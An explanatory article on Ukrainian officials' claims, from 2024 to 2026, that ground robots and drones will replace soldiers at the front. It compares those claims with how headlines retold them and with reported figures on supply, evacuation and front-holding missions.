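# Ukraine's claim that robots will replace soldiers at the front

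## What officials said, and how headlines retold it

Since 2024 Ukrainian officials have said that ground robots and drones will replace soldiers at the front of the war with Russia, which began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Mykhailo Fedorov and General Oleksandr Syrskyi did the most to publicize the idea. Fedorov headed Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation from 2019 and became defence minister in January 2026, and Syrskyi took command of the armed forces in early 2024. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov and then, as PBS reported, Syrskyi. The press often shortens what the two men said to "robots instead of people", which is much stronger than most of what either said in office. A robot can carry water to a trench so that a soldier doesn't have to make the dangerous trip, but soldiers are still needed to hold the trench.

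Ukraine does have a shortage of people, though its size is hard to measure. Fedorov told Euronews (2024) that having fewer people than Russia was "basic maths." In an August 2025 interview, published in abridged English as RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine must constantly prepare for war with Russia*, Syrskyi put Ukraine's mobilisation reserve at 2 to 5 million people and Russia's at 20 to 25 million. Those figures make Russia's reserve between 4 and 12.5 times as large as Ukraine's. Russia's total population is only somewhat more than three times Ukraine's, according to *Minister*, Court's (2024) report for the Kyiv Independent, so even the lowest of those ratios gives Russia a larger advantage than population alone would. Part of the reason may be that Ukraine conscripts men only from the age of 25 (The National, 2026).

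Drones watch the ground near the front and strike what moves there. Soldiers call this strip the kill zone. Within about a year it grew from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. By July 2026 it was wider than the roughly 29-kilometre range of a standard artillery shell, Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Getting to a position and back became the most dangerous job at the front. Units lost so many pick-up trucks on supply and evacuation runs that they ran short.

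Ground robots fill this gap. A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a wheeled or tracked machine with no one aboard. The heavy versions carry up to 500 kilograms over dozens of kilometres of rough ground, according to a Defence Ministry description in Ukrinform's *MoD reveals tasks performed by robotic systems on front line*. In nearly every case a person drives the machine from a control panel, using its day and night cameras and a radio or satellite link. The driver works in a crew equipped with batteries, antennas, signal repeaters and repair kits, and the army now trains operators as a separate military speciality. Reuters reporters watched such a crew at work in a command centre in the Kharkiv region, for a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The operators, who still decide when to fire, sat at screens out of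 reach of enemy drones and used handheld controllers to spray a tree line with a machine gun mounted on a robot.

### The statements in order

Officials have made three different claims, which need very different evidence: that robots can take over the most dangerous tasks, that they can offset Russia's advantage in numbers, and that they can replace a definite share of the infantry. A single robot that brings back a wounded man is some evidence for the first claim. To offset a shortage of soldiers, robots have to free more people than they occupy. In September 2026, InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group, proposed measuring this by counting the human hours in the kill zone that machine hours have replaced, then counting the people in the rear who charge, repair, program and recover the machines. (Vorobiova (2026), in *Федоров представил "Армию роботов"*, reported the proposal for the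 Ukrainian magazine Focus.) To replace a share of the infantry, robots have to do what infantry does, including holding a position.

Fedorov first promised an "Army of Robots" in November 2023, by analogy with his ministry's drone programme, the Army of Drones. He gave no details, as Euromaidan Press' *Minister* (2023) pointed out. On 12 March 2024 Fedorov, then deputy prime minister as well as digital minister, wrote on Telegram that the main purpose of ground robots was to minimise human involvement on the battlefield and so save soldiers' lives and health. In the same post he called them "an asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical superiority". Rubryka (2024) gave a fuller list of the uses he had in mind: laying and clearing mines, carrying ammunition, evacuating the wounded, firing from gun turrets, and driving up to a target and exploding. Most of this was still planned. More than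 50 models had gone through trials on a training ground, and Fedorov expected them on the battlefield "in a few months". He did not say how many soldiers they would replace.

Syrskyi came closest to the slogan that summer. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Syrsky* (2024), he wrote on Telegram on 12 July 2024 that robotic and unmanned systems could allow the army to withdraw personnel from the most dangerous areas and replace them with robots. The agency gave this in reported speech, so his exact words may have differed a little. He was writing only about the most dangerous areas, and he added that the army had yet to work out tactics for combat robots.

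In August 2024 Fedorov gave the French newspaper *Le Monde* an interview that appears to be the source of the prediction that robots will outnumber soldiers. The prediction may not be his. It is the headline of an English summary, *Robots Will Outnumber Soldiers on the Battlefield* (Frolova, 2024), published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet that grew out of the Ukrainian state's fundraising platform, but the article does not quote him making it. In the article, Fedorov explains that asymmetrical warfare means using technologies the enemy does not expect, and concedes that robotisation alone will not defeat the Russian forces. Even if he did make the prediction, it would be a weak forecast of replacement, because Ukraine contracted for 1.6 million flying drones in 2024 alone, according to Reuters' *Ukraine sees use of uncrewed ground vehicles, AI-targeting drones surging next year* (2024), and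 that is already more machines than the country has soldiers.

Oleksandr Borniakov, one of Fedorov's deputies, was the first official to estimate what share of soldiers robots could replace. He told an economic forum in Odesa on 13 September 2024 that robotic systems could replace half of the troops on the front line, with 30 people covering a stretch of trench that then took about 70. Myshakova (2024), in *Robots might replace half of frontline troops, Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry says*, also quoted him as saying, just before he gave those numbers, that the ministry was testing "a concept at training grounds". Borniakov, a civilian official who was also asking investors for money at the time, was making a projection about a scheme that no brigade had tried in combat.

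Fedorov was more modest three months later. "Next year, I believe, we need tens of thousands," he told Reuters in an interview published in December 2024, after a year in which Ukraine had bought several thousand ground robots. The robots were to bring ammunition and supplies to the infantry in the trenches and take the wounded out, so on this account they would support soldiers who stayed at the front.

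In the August 2025 RBC-Ukraine interview, Syrskyi called remotely operated weapons one way to make up for the shortage of people. Ukrainian News' *Formation of robotic ground complex units another step in development* reported that when he announced new units of ground robots on Facebook, he described unmanned systems as working with infantry and artillery. He did not present robots as a substitute for the rest of the army.

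The boldest claim from a serving commander dates from March 2026. "We will replace a third of soldiers with robots," said Brigadier General Andrii Biletsky, who commands the Third Army Corps, in an interview that Kohanets summarised in *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*. The claim is about infantry, and the plan covers only Biletsky's own corps, with a target date of the end of 2026, as his adviser Vladyslav Sobolevskyi explained in Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. The Lowy Institute reported a softer version, in which units that make active use of ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry at the front. It is hard to tell which version Biletsky would stand by. In September 2026 Reuters still described the one-third figure as something the corps wanted to reach.

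At the end of July 2026 Fedorov, by then out of office and a private citizen, told Kramer that robots and drones "should be doing the fighting wherever possible". He added that sensors, machine guns on automatic turrets and drones could replace most front-line infantry. Kramer wrote "most", but *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the interview a day later, used "much". With either word, this is the strongest form of the claim from either of the two men, and it goes further than anything Fedorov said in office.

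### Where the slogan comes from

In Ukrainian the slogan would be "роботи замість людей", robots instead of people. Neither Fedorov nor Syrskyi is on record as using it. It is a summary, and the closest wordings with "instead of" come mostly from journalists. KP.UA titled a September 2026 feature on ground robots *Залізо замість людей*, "iron instead of people". Vorobiova opened her article on Fedorov's latest project by writing that it would put robotic systems at the front instead of soldiers, but then reported him as saying that the most dangerous tasks should gradually pass from soldiers to machines. An older variant, *Let robots perish, not people*, is the headline of a 112.ua article about the General Staff, in which an official, Vitaliy Dobryansky, says only that robotic platforms could help cut losses of personnel by 30 per cent. That figure refers to casualties and is easy to confuse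 with a 30 per cent cut in the number of infantrymen.

Officials came close to saying that robots will replace soldiers. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* covered Zelenskyy's April 2026 remarks praising the robots, in which he spoke of a machine going into the most dangerous areas "instead of a warrior". The Defence Ministry said that "machines, not people, should fight" in the same text that explained how much work a human operator does. On 26 September 2026 Fedorov launched an Army of Robots for the second time, now as a private network of defence firms, with the line "Robots should fight, not people" (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). His list of jobs for the robots had grown since 2024. *Федоров оголосив про запуск "Армії роботів"* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that it now includes defending positions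 and going first into places where soldiers now risk their lives.

The ministry and Fedorov both use "should", so their statements express an aim. "Robots instead of people" has no verb, so a reader can take it for a wish, a plan or a description of the front today.

### "Kiev to replace soldiers with robots"

The retelling that differs most from its source is that of Syrskyi's interview, which RBC-Ukraine published on Monday 18 August 2025. In the passage on manpower, Syrskyi said that Ukraine naturally had fewer people to mobilise than Russia. He offered three remedies, two of which were about getting more and better soldiers. The first was high-tech equipment that needs no crew, or weapons that soldiers can operate from a distance, which should keep losses down. He then said, "The second priority is improving the quality of training." He argued that a well-trained soldier has a far better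 chance of surviving, and said the army had lengthened basic training to 51 days. He also hoped that the careers of civilians who had risen to command would attract volunteers.

Three days later the Russian state broadcaster RT published *Kiev to replace soldiers with robots* (2025), with the words "top general" attached to the headline. The article is more accurate than its title. It correctly reported that Syrskyi said Ukraine had a much smaller pool of recruits than Russia, that he called remote weapons "one way" of compensating, and that the army planned to deliver 15,000 ground robots that year. A defence source in Kharkiv also described the shortage, telling The National in May 2026 that Ukraine had probably turned to robots because it was "absolutely desperate" to make up for a lack of manpower.

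RT left out the training, which made one remedy among several read like the whole plan. Its headline then presented that plan as replacing soldiers with machines, which Syrskyi had not announced. An editor should have questioned that claim, since 15,000 machines of every type, spread along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, come to roughly a dozen per kilometre before any losses. The Ukrainian outlet Babel covered the same interview and the same 15,000 robots without mentioning replacement. Kravchenko's headline, *Air defense sights, aerial drones, evacuation platforms*, named things Syrskyi had discussed.

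RT also gave a casualty figure that is not credible. Its sub-headline put Ukraine's losses at "nearly 2 million troops", citing "recent reports". Further down, the article gives 1.7 million killed and missing, and the reports rest on a digital card index that Russian hackers had allegedly obtained. Nine months later, The National put the number of Ukrainian soldiers killed at more than 55,000. That count is probably low and does not claim to cover the missing, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but RT's is about thirty times as large. RT's figure is also implausible given the size of Ukraine's entire mobilisation reserve, which Syrskyi estimated at 2 to 5 million. At even one wounded for each man killed, the low ratio he gave for Russian forces at Bakhmut, 1.7 million dead and missing would imply total casualties of more than 3 million.

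Russian propaganda doesn't explain all of this, because a Ukrainian outlet did much the same thing the following spring. On 18 April 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that the ministry would contract for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year. He stated the purpose: "100% of frontline logistics should be performed by robotic systems." UNITED24 Media reported the news in *Ukraine Moves to Replace Frontline Soldiers With 25,000 Ground Robots* (Khomenko, 2026). The headline can be defended, since soldiers who drive supplies through the kill zone are front-line soldiers by any reasonable standard, and Fedorov also mentioned cheap strike robots among the ministry's other projects. Still, most readers will picture a robot in a trench with a rifle, while Fedorov's goal was about deliveries.

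RT and UNITED24 Media ran nearly the same headline, though RT had an interest in showing that Ukraine had run out of men and UNITED24 Media in showing that it had found something better. Western editors, with less at stake, had used a similar headline earlier. AFP's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024) was about machines for dangerous tasks such as spying on trenches. In August 2026 the Russian site Yuzhny Federalny (2026) retold a Bloomberg report under a headline saying that the Ukrainian army was replacing soldiers with robots because of an acute shortage of people. In the article's second paragraph, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, explains that the machines are there to help soldiers, not to replace them entirely.

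## Ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers

Fedorov aims to move all front-line supply to robots, and supply is the work in which machines have replaced soldiers the most. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation trips and 2 per cent are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

### A supply trip

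The crew plans the trip in DELTA, the army's digital system for running combat operations, and loads the robot with ammunition, food and water. A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Machines instead of people* (2026). That is far more than a soldier could carry on foot. Units received 1,028 robots worth 487 million hryvnias through one state marketplace, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). The average price was about 474,000 hryvnias, or roughly $11,000.

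Eugene, who commands a ground-robot company in the 92nd Assault Brigade, told Asia Times that his crews drive at night and steer by trees, towers and roads. If a robot can do the job, he sends nobody closer than five kilometres to the front. This keeps people out of the most dangerous stretch, but the kill zone can be much deeper, so Russian drones can still reach a loading point just outside his limit. Some routes are also much longer. *Ukraine's New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km*, published by UNITED24 Media, reports that an amphibious robot covered 40 kilometres of land and water on its first supply run.

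The driver needs a working link to the robot for the whole trip. Jamming easily cuts analogue radio, so crews use Wi-Fi relayed from node to node, Starlink satellite terminals and mobile-phone networks at the same time. According to The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*, this greatly improves resilience but adds a lot to the price of a robot. Driving without a link is still rare. In December 2026 the manufacturer Tencore announced that AI had driven its robots on a 17-hour front-line route (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*).

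Russian drones also wait in ambush beside the roads. Destroyed robots litter the approaches to the city of Kostyantynivka, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, and Ukrainian units now use robots with machine guns to shoot the waiting drones before a supply robot comes past. If the supply robot gets through, the infantry unload it and the driver brings it back. If it breaks down on the way, the crew may need a second mission to recover it.

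When a ground robot delivers supplies successfully, it spares a truck driver the trip. It also reduces the need for drone units to drop supplies into trenches, a job for which they had been diverting their heavy bombers, as the Lowy Institute pointed out in *Drone wall, robot shield*.

### An evacuation

Crews evacuate the wounded with the same machines and links, but they have to be more careful about when to send the robot and how to drive it. A wounded soldier may have to wait for days or weeks. In the meantime, one medical unit sends medicine by aerial drone, including filled syringes, and explains remotely how to inject it. When the robot sets out, other units try to draw attention away from it with decoy manoeuvres, artillery and drones. No medic rides along, and the driver has to avoid shaking the patient. "You shouldn't make any sudden movements," an operator told AFP in *How Ukrainian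 soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues*, published by The Standard.

Some of these trips fail. Russian drones and artillery now target the evacuation robots, and Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes how rescuers needed four machines to bring out one casualty. Commanders also call off missions, as the Asia Times reporter saw when visiting Eugene's company.

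The argument for using robots anyway is clearest where people have already attempted a rescue. Asia Times describes soldiers using an M113 armoured vehicle to try to reach one casualty. A drone hit the M113 and killed its driver, and six more soldiers were injured on later missions to rescue the same man. In another case, a robot didn't replace a stretcher party but made a trip that no stretcher party could have made. Three badly wounded soldiers had been stranded near Russian positions for a month, and every other way of getting them out had failed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone rescues three wounded soldiers stranded for month* (2025) reports that an Ardal, a Ukrainian-made ground robot, carried them more than 17 kilometres to safety.

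Robots also fill in for vehicles that Ukraine doesn't have. The country is about 80 per cent short of the armoured medical vehicles it needs, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*. The manufacturer she quotes sees robots and armoured vehicles as complements. It sells both, so it has a reason to take that view, though it also has little reason to understate what robots can do.

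### Counting missions

After each trip, officials verify the result, and DELTA produces a report and awards the unit "ePoints". The unit can spend these on drones, jamming equipment or more robots in an online shop run by Brave1, the state's defence-technology platform. Evacuating one wounded soldier earns 70 to 120 points, depending on how hard the mission was, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*.

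The ministry's monthly counts come from these reports. The table lists them to October 2026, published in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Роботизовані комплекси вперше виконали понад 30 000 місій за місяць* (2026), with a daily average added.

| Month (2026) | Missions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
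| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The ten months add up to 171,253 missions. The ministry adjusts the figures slightly after publishing them. For example, its early September release, *Robots at work* (2026), gave 25,143 missions for August, which brought the year's total to 111,377.

The growth is real, but some of it probably comes from better reporting. The government decided only in September 2025 to give points for supply runs by ground robot, as dev.ua reported in *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* (2025), and 82 units joined the DELTA scheme within two weeks that December. The points gave units that already used robots a reason to record every trip. The Insider (2026) counted 67 units using ground robots on missions in November 2025 and 167 in March 2026. Over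 the same months the ministry's count of missions roughly tripled, from about 2,900 to 9,072, so the average unit went from about 43 missions a month to 54. Most of the increase that winter therefore came from additional units, but it is hard to say how many of them had already been using robots without reporting it.

A much lower figure, about 2,000 missions in six months, is sometimes attributed to Syrskyi, but it looks like a misreading. A December 2025 Business Insider story, reposted as Business News Orange County's *Ukraine's ground robots are surging in popularity* (2025), quoted Syrskyi as saying that aerial drones had flown 304,000 missions in November and that this number had been growing for six months. The story then gave the figure of 2,000 missions by ground robots "in the same timeframe", which meant November. Syrskyi's next monthly summary supports this, with nearly 2,100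 robot missions in December alone, according to ArmyInform's *December became the first Month in which USF Units eliminated as many* (2026).

Even read correctly, Syrskyi's numbers don't match the ministry's. The ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) gives over 2,900 missions for November. For December, the ministry verified 4,300 supply runs in two weeks, about twice the 2,000 Syrskyi reported for the whole month. Leaving out supply runs would not explain the gap. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October* quotes Syrskyi as saying that robots delivered nearly 300,000 kilograms in October 2025. At 250 kilograms a load, that is about 1,200 trips, which would fit within a total of 2,000. The two offices may collect reports from different sets of units. Comparing Syrskyi's 2,000 with the ministry's 31,398 therefore doesn't show that use grew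 sixteenfold in a year.

### How much of the supply has moved

August's 811 trips a day, spread over a front of about 1,200 kilometres, come to two trips every three days for each kilometre. October's figure is still less than one trip, with a little over 200 kilograms of cargo, per kilometre per day. So robots can't yet be a routine presence along the whole line. Their use is uneven, though, because units send them where the fighting is worst, and some sectors may see dozens of trips a day. The share of supplies that robots carry can't be calculated, because the ministry's releases don't include a total for everything that moves by truck, by aerial drone and on soldiers' backs.

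The best available estimate of how much front-line supply robots handle covers only one formation, the Third Army Corps. In November 2026 a battalion commander, Andrii Kupriianov, estimated the share there at about 80 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The corps, which wants to replace a third of its infantry, is far from typical. It ran more than 18,000 robot missions and moved 4,500 tons of cargo in the year to June 2026, according to Kohanets, in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. If the corps counts trips the way the ministry does, that is between a quarter and a third of all the missions recorded in Ukraine over the same period. If it is that far ahead, the share for the rest of the army must be well below 80 per cent.

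Fedorov's goal of 100 per cent was therefore far off when he left office. Earlier in April, the ministry had spoken more cautiously of moving supply tasks to robots where possible.

### Orders and deliveries

Reaching the goal depends partly on how many robots the army gets. Officials have tended to announce round numbers and then report results in a different unit, so planned deliveries have to be compared with a count of contracts.

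The plan for 2025 was 15,000 robots. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that industry delivered exactly that many, up from 2,000 in 2024. The defence ministry's statements imply about 12,500, since in June 2026 Fedorov described the 25,000 robots then under contract as twice the number for all of 2025 (Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026)). Denys Shmyhal, defence minister before Fedorov, said that deliveries in 2025 had exceeded the army's order, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense fully fulfilled the army's request*. These accounts are compatible if the order was smaller than the plan and brigades and volunteers bought the rest, but the 15,000 may also just be the planned number reported as deliveries.

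Fedorov had promised contracts for 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026. In late August, nearly two months after that deadline, the ministry reported "more than 22,000" since January in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). It correctly described this as nearly double the total for 2025 but did not mention the 25,000 target.

In April Zelenskyy ordered at least 50,000 robots to be in the field in 2026. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, told Asia Times (2026) that he expected Ukraine to exceed this number once brigades' own purchases were counted. By late August units had used their ePoints to order robots worth nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias, which buys about 4,000 machines at the average price above. That would bring the total to about 26,000 at most, assuming the ministry's figure doesn't already include any of them. Brigades also buy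 robots with donations and other money, so Shmyryov could still be right, but they would have to buy a great many more that way.

If all 22,000 robots had been at the front in October, they would have averaged only one or two recorded trips each that month. But many were presumably still in factories, and Russian drones had destroyed others.

### What a mission saves

In April 2026, after a count of 22,000 robot missions in the previous three months, Zelenskyy said that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times", according to 404 Media. This is literally true only if every trip would have killed someone had soldiers made it. If two soldiers made each trip in a pick-up truck, each would have to face a one-in-two chance of dying every time. By that reckoning, robots would also have prevented 22,000 deaths in a single winter, equal to two-fifths of the 55,000 that The National reported for the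 entire war.

A more sensible estimate multiplies the number of people who would have gone by their risk of being killed. Suppose, for illustration, that two soldiers would have made each trip and each faced a 2 per cent risk. Then 22,000 trips would save about 880 lives. That would still be a remarkable result for three months, though the real number could be several times higher or lower. A truck carries more than a robot, so several robot missions may replace only one dangerous drive. But the M113 case shows that a single evacuation attempt by people can leave one person dead and six injured.

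Evacuations are also a small share of the missions. The Third Army Corps moved more than 600 wounded soldiers in its 18,000 missions, or about one for every 30 trips. Some robots carry the dead, so soldiers don't have to go and fetch them. The ministry has been more careful in its releases than the president was. In August, it described the missions as lives "potentially saved".

### Losses and crews

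Eugene told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his company lost two robots in 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to an operator's mistake. At that rate, losses add about 16,000 hryvnias (a few hundred dollars) to the cost of each trip, which is very little compared with a truck and its driver. If the same rate held across October's missions, Ukraine would have lost more than 1,000 robots that month. A year of such losses would roughly equal the number of robots Ukraine contracted for in 2025.

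Elsewhere, robots fail much more often. An officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions four out of five don't arrive. If every failure means a lost robot, each successful delivery of ammunition uses up four, together worth about 1.9 million hryvnias. The official counts probably understate these losses, because units earn points for confirmed missions and have no similar reason to record a robot destroyed on the way.

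A ground robot needs more people than its own crew. Other soldiers fly the drones that watch its route, and Eugene's company has a former software engineer who writes custom programs for its machines. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote control doesn't drastically reduce the number of people a task requires, but that the operator survives when the robot is lost. This helps an army short of soldiers more slowly than the slogan promises, because Ukraine has fewer drivers to replace but still needs drivers.

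## Holding ground with drones and fewer infantry

Holding a trench means staying there day and night and dealing with anyone who reaches it, while a supply robot only has to unload and return. Ukraine has responded to its shortage of infantry mainly by stopping all but a few attackers before they reach its trenches, mostly with flying drones.

### The drone line

Rustem Umierov, then defence minister, announced the Drone Line on 9 February 2025. According to *Ukraine's defence minister announces launch of revolutionary Drone Line project* (Tyshchenko, 2025), the first phase expanded five of Ukraine's best drone units: the K-2, Achilles and Rarog regiments, the Magyar's Birds brigade and the border guards' Phoenix regiment. They were to create a kill zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep. Umierov's successor, Denys Shmyhal, later spoke of a zone up to 30 kilometres deep, as UNN's *Ukraine plans to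 create a Kill Zone with drone lines* reported.

Reconnaissance drones watch the approaches, and when they spot someone moving, a crew sends an FPV drone or a bomber drone. The infantry should then have only a few surviving attackers to fight, with help from drones overhead. Umierov called infantry and drones a "single strike system", so he was counting on infantry from the start.

By April 2026 the programme had more than 1,000 crews, or roughly one per kilometre of front, though not all could be on duty at once. In March they struck more than 10,500 Russian soldiers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Drone Line units strike every fourth enemy target* (2026), or about one soldier per crew every three days. In an interview for Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026), Fedorov put total Russian losses at about 35,000 killed and wounded a month, which would make the drone line's share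 about 30 per cent. This roughly matches the Defence Ministry's statement, reported by Glavnoe, that the crews accounted for a third of the Russian soldiers lost in January and February.

All these numbers come from the ministry that runs the programme or from the drone forces themselves. The Unmanned Systems Forces took over the five units in June 2025 and log results in their own electronic journal. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, announced that hits had risen by 804.7 per cent in his first hundred days, according to 112.ua's *The power of drones increased effectiveness by 804%*. But he had just gained five strong units and a new reporting system, so the rise is a poor measure of how much the crews improved.

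Fedorov also set a casualty threshold that the drones had not yet reached. In February 2026 he said that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that further advance would become impossible if losses rose above 200.

### Half, a third and the people in the rear

Borniakov hoped to cut the number of people holding 1 to 2 kilometres of trench from 70 to 30. He called this "half", though it is a cut of 57 per cent, and it would leave 15 to 30 people per kilometre instead of 35 to 70. He listed laying mines, clearing them and electronic warfare as tasks for the machines, so many of the 40 people he hoped to remove may not have been riflemen.

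By Borniakov's figures, his scheme would free between 24,000 and 48,000 people across the whole front of about 1,200 kilometres, not counting the soldiers who relieve them. Analysts put the army's total shortfall at 300,000, Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* for Defense News. Even if everything had worked, the scheme would have covered less than a sixth of that shortfall.

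Parts of the front have since come to be held by far fewer soldiers than Borniakov proposed. In some sectors, according to Livingstone, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. Borniakov's reduced garrison would have had at least 75. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Much of this reduction happened because brigades ran out of infantry and had to cover the gaps with drones, mines and artillery, so it would be wrong to credit robots with it.

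In a television interview that Low (2026) reposted, Biletsky spoke of moving up to 30 per cent of his corps' infantrymen back from the line of contact by the end of 2026, and up to 80 per cent in the near future. The rest would become a small elite force for jobs that robots can't do. The 2026 target covers only his own corps' infantry and doesn't require anyone to leave the army, so the corps would still have to feed, pay and eventually replace the soldiers it moves back.

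The army also needs people to run the robots. Suppose, for illustration, that four infantrymen hold a position and another four relieve them. If an armed robot takes over, someone has to be ready to fire it at any hour, which takes three operators on eight-hour shifts. Three more people fly the drones that look for attackers, and two drive out batteries and ammunition and do the repairs. That still adds up to eight people, so the army has freed nobody, though all eight now spend most of their time well behind the trench.

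Replacing infantry with drones and robots saves more manpower if one drone crew can watch several positions, or one operator can run several robots. It saves less if the infantrymen can't do the new jobs. Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that a ground robot is much harder to operate than a flying drone because there are many more obstacles, and that even an experienced drone pilot can't simply sit down and do it (*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026).

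Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that replacing most front-line positions would take roughly 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year. Her estimate may be high, since her industry would profit from orders on that scale, but even half her lower figure, 75,000, is well above the 50,000 that Zelenskyy wanted in 2026.

### Dobropillia, August 2025

Six months after Umierov's announcement, Russian troops were attacking around the city of Pokrovsk about fifty times a day, in small groups spread over a wide front. Near the town of Dobropillia, where infantry was missing, some of these groups advanced 10 to 12 kilometres, about as deep as the drone belt was supposed to be.

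Syrskyi told RBC-Ukraine that the attackers were able to advance near Dobropillia because ravines, rivers and thick summer vegetation hid them, and because Ukraine had no continuous front line there "for objective reasons". His remedy was to send in more soldiers, airborne troops who cleared the settlements and the land around them. Syrskyi didn't say how many drone crews had been watching the sector, so Dobropillia doesn't prove that a fully staffed drone line would fail.

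Drones can make ground deadly to cross and still fail to hold it. Suppose each of the fifty daily attacks involves three men, and drones stop nine out of ten of the men. Fifteen still get through every day. Infantry can search the cellars and tree lines where they hide and deal with them a few at a time. Without infantry, about a hundred would gather behind the Ukrainian positions within a week, where they could attack the drone crews. Drones would have to stop almost every attacker to hold a sector alone, and they are least likely to do so in the kind of terrain Syrskyi described.

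George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Asia Times that he expects armies will always need "old-fashioned infantry to occupy and control terrain".

However, many thinly held sectors did hold. According to *100 days in, what changed for Ukraine's soldiers under Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi?* (Terajima, 2026), Russian gains slowed significantly over 2026, although Ukraine's army remained badly short of people. The southern front stabilised, and Russian forces failed to get far beyond Pokrovsk. The exception was the city of Kostiantynivka, most of which Russian forces overran that summer. With so few infantry, the overall improvement is hard to explain without giving drones a large share of the credit, though mines, artillery and strikes on Russian supply lines also helped.

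The Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making* (2026) reports that some commanders kept listing positions as held after no infantry were left in them. Admitting the loss could bring an investigation or an impossible order to retake the position. Some of the thinnest sectors may therefore have been held only in reports. Still, false reports can't slow an enemy's advance for months, so they don't explain the wider improvement.

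### A robot in place of a garrison

The best-known case of a robot holding ground comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, part of Biletsky's corps. In the summer of 2025 the brigade posted a DevDroid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, at what a corps spokesperson called a key intersection. Aerial drones looked for Russian soldiers, and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun when the drones found any. Over 45 days, the Russians never got into the position and no Ukrainians died, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), the military's own account.

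The robot's crew pulled it back from the intersection every two days for about four hours of rearming, charging and maintenance, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*. Over 45 days that adds up to nearly four days away, when something else, presumably the drones, had to cover the position. The gun carries 300 rounds, which is less than a minute of continuous fire. "There is never enough of it," an official told Washington Technology about battery charge, and said the same about ammunition.

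Everything known about the episode comes from the unit, its corps and the manufacturer. The company commander, who goes by the call sign Makar, told the story in an interview with DevDroid, which sells the robot for $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The details are also a little hard to reconcile. The corps spokesperson described constant attacks on the intersection, while Particle.news' summary of the unit's account says the Russians never hit or even detected the robot. Both can be true if the attackers came in small groups and the drones spotted them early. But then the episode doesn't show that the robot could survive being found, and Barros warns that armed robots remain vulnerable to FPV drones and mines.

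Other units have had less success with armed robots or been less willing to keep trying them. The Kastus Kalinoŭski Regiment, a Belarusian volunteer unit, tried robots with machine guns and now uses its robots mainly for supplies.

### The quarrel of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Zelenskyy announced that Fedorov, who had been defence minister for six months, would not be in the new government. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities. On 21 July Zelenskyy gave in to one of their demands by replacing Syrskyi with Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi.

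Fedorov and the generals disagreed about infantry. In May he told Kramer that the kill zone would one day have no people in it, and after his dismissal he said machines could replace most front-line infantry. Seasoned generals called his ideas fanciful or naive. Some commanders thought that anyone who expected a quick move to unmanned fighting no longer understood conditions in the trenches.

The argument had become public in April, when the 425th Assault Regiment, known as Skelia, lost four armoured vehicles in an attack near Pokrovsk. Serhii Sternenko, an adviser to Fedorov, said it was a crime to treat soldiers this way. The regiment replied that it had taken the risk to reach comrades who needed help, and suggested that Sternenko enlist. The two sides were arguing about when an attack is worth soldiers' lives, not about robots.

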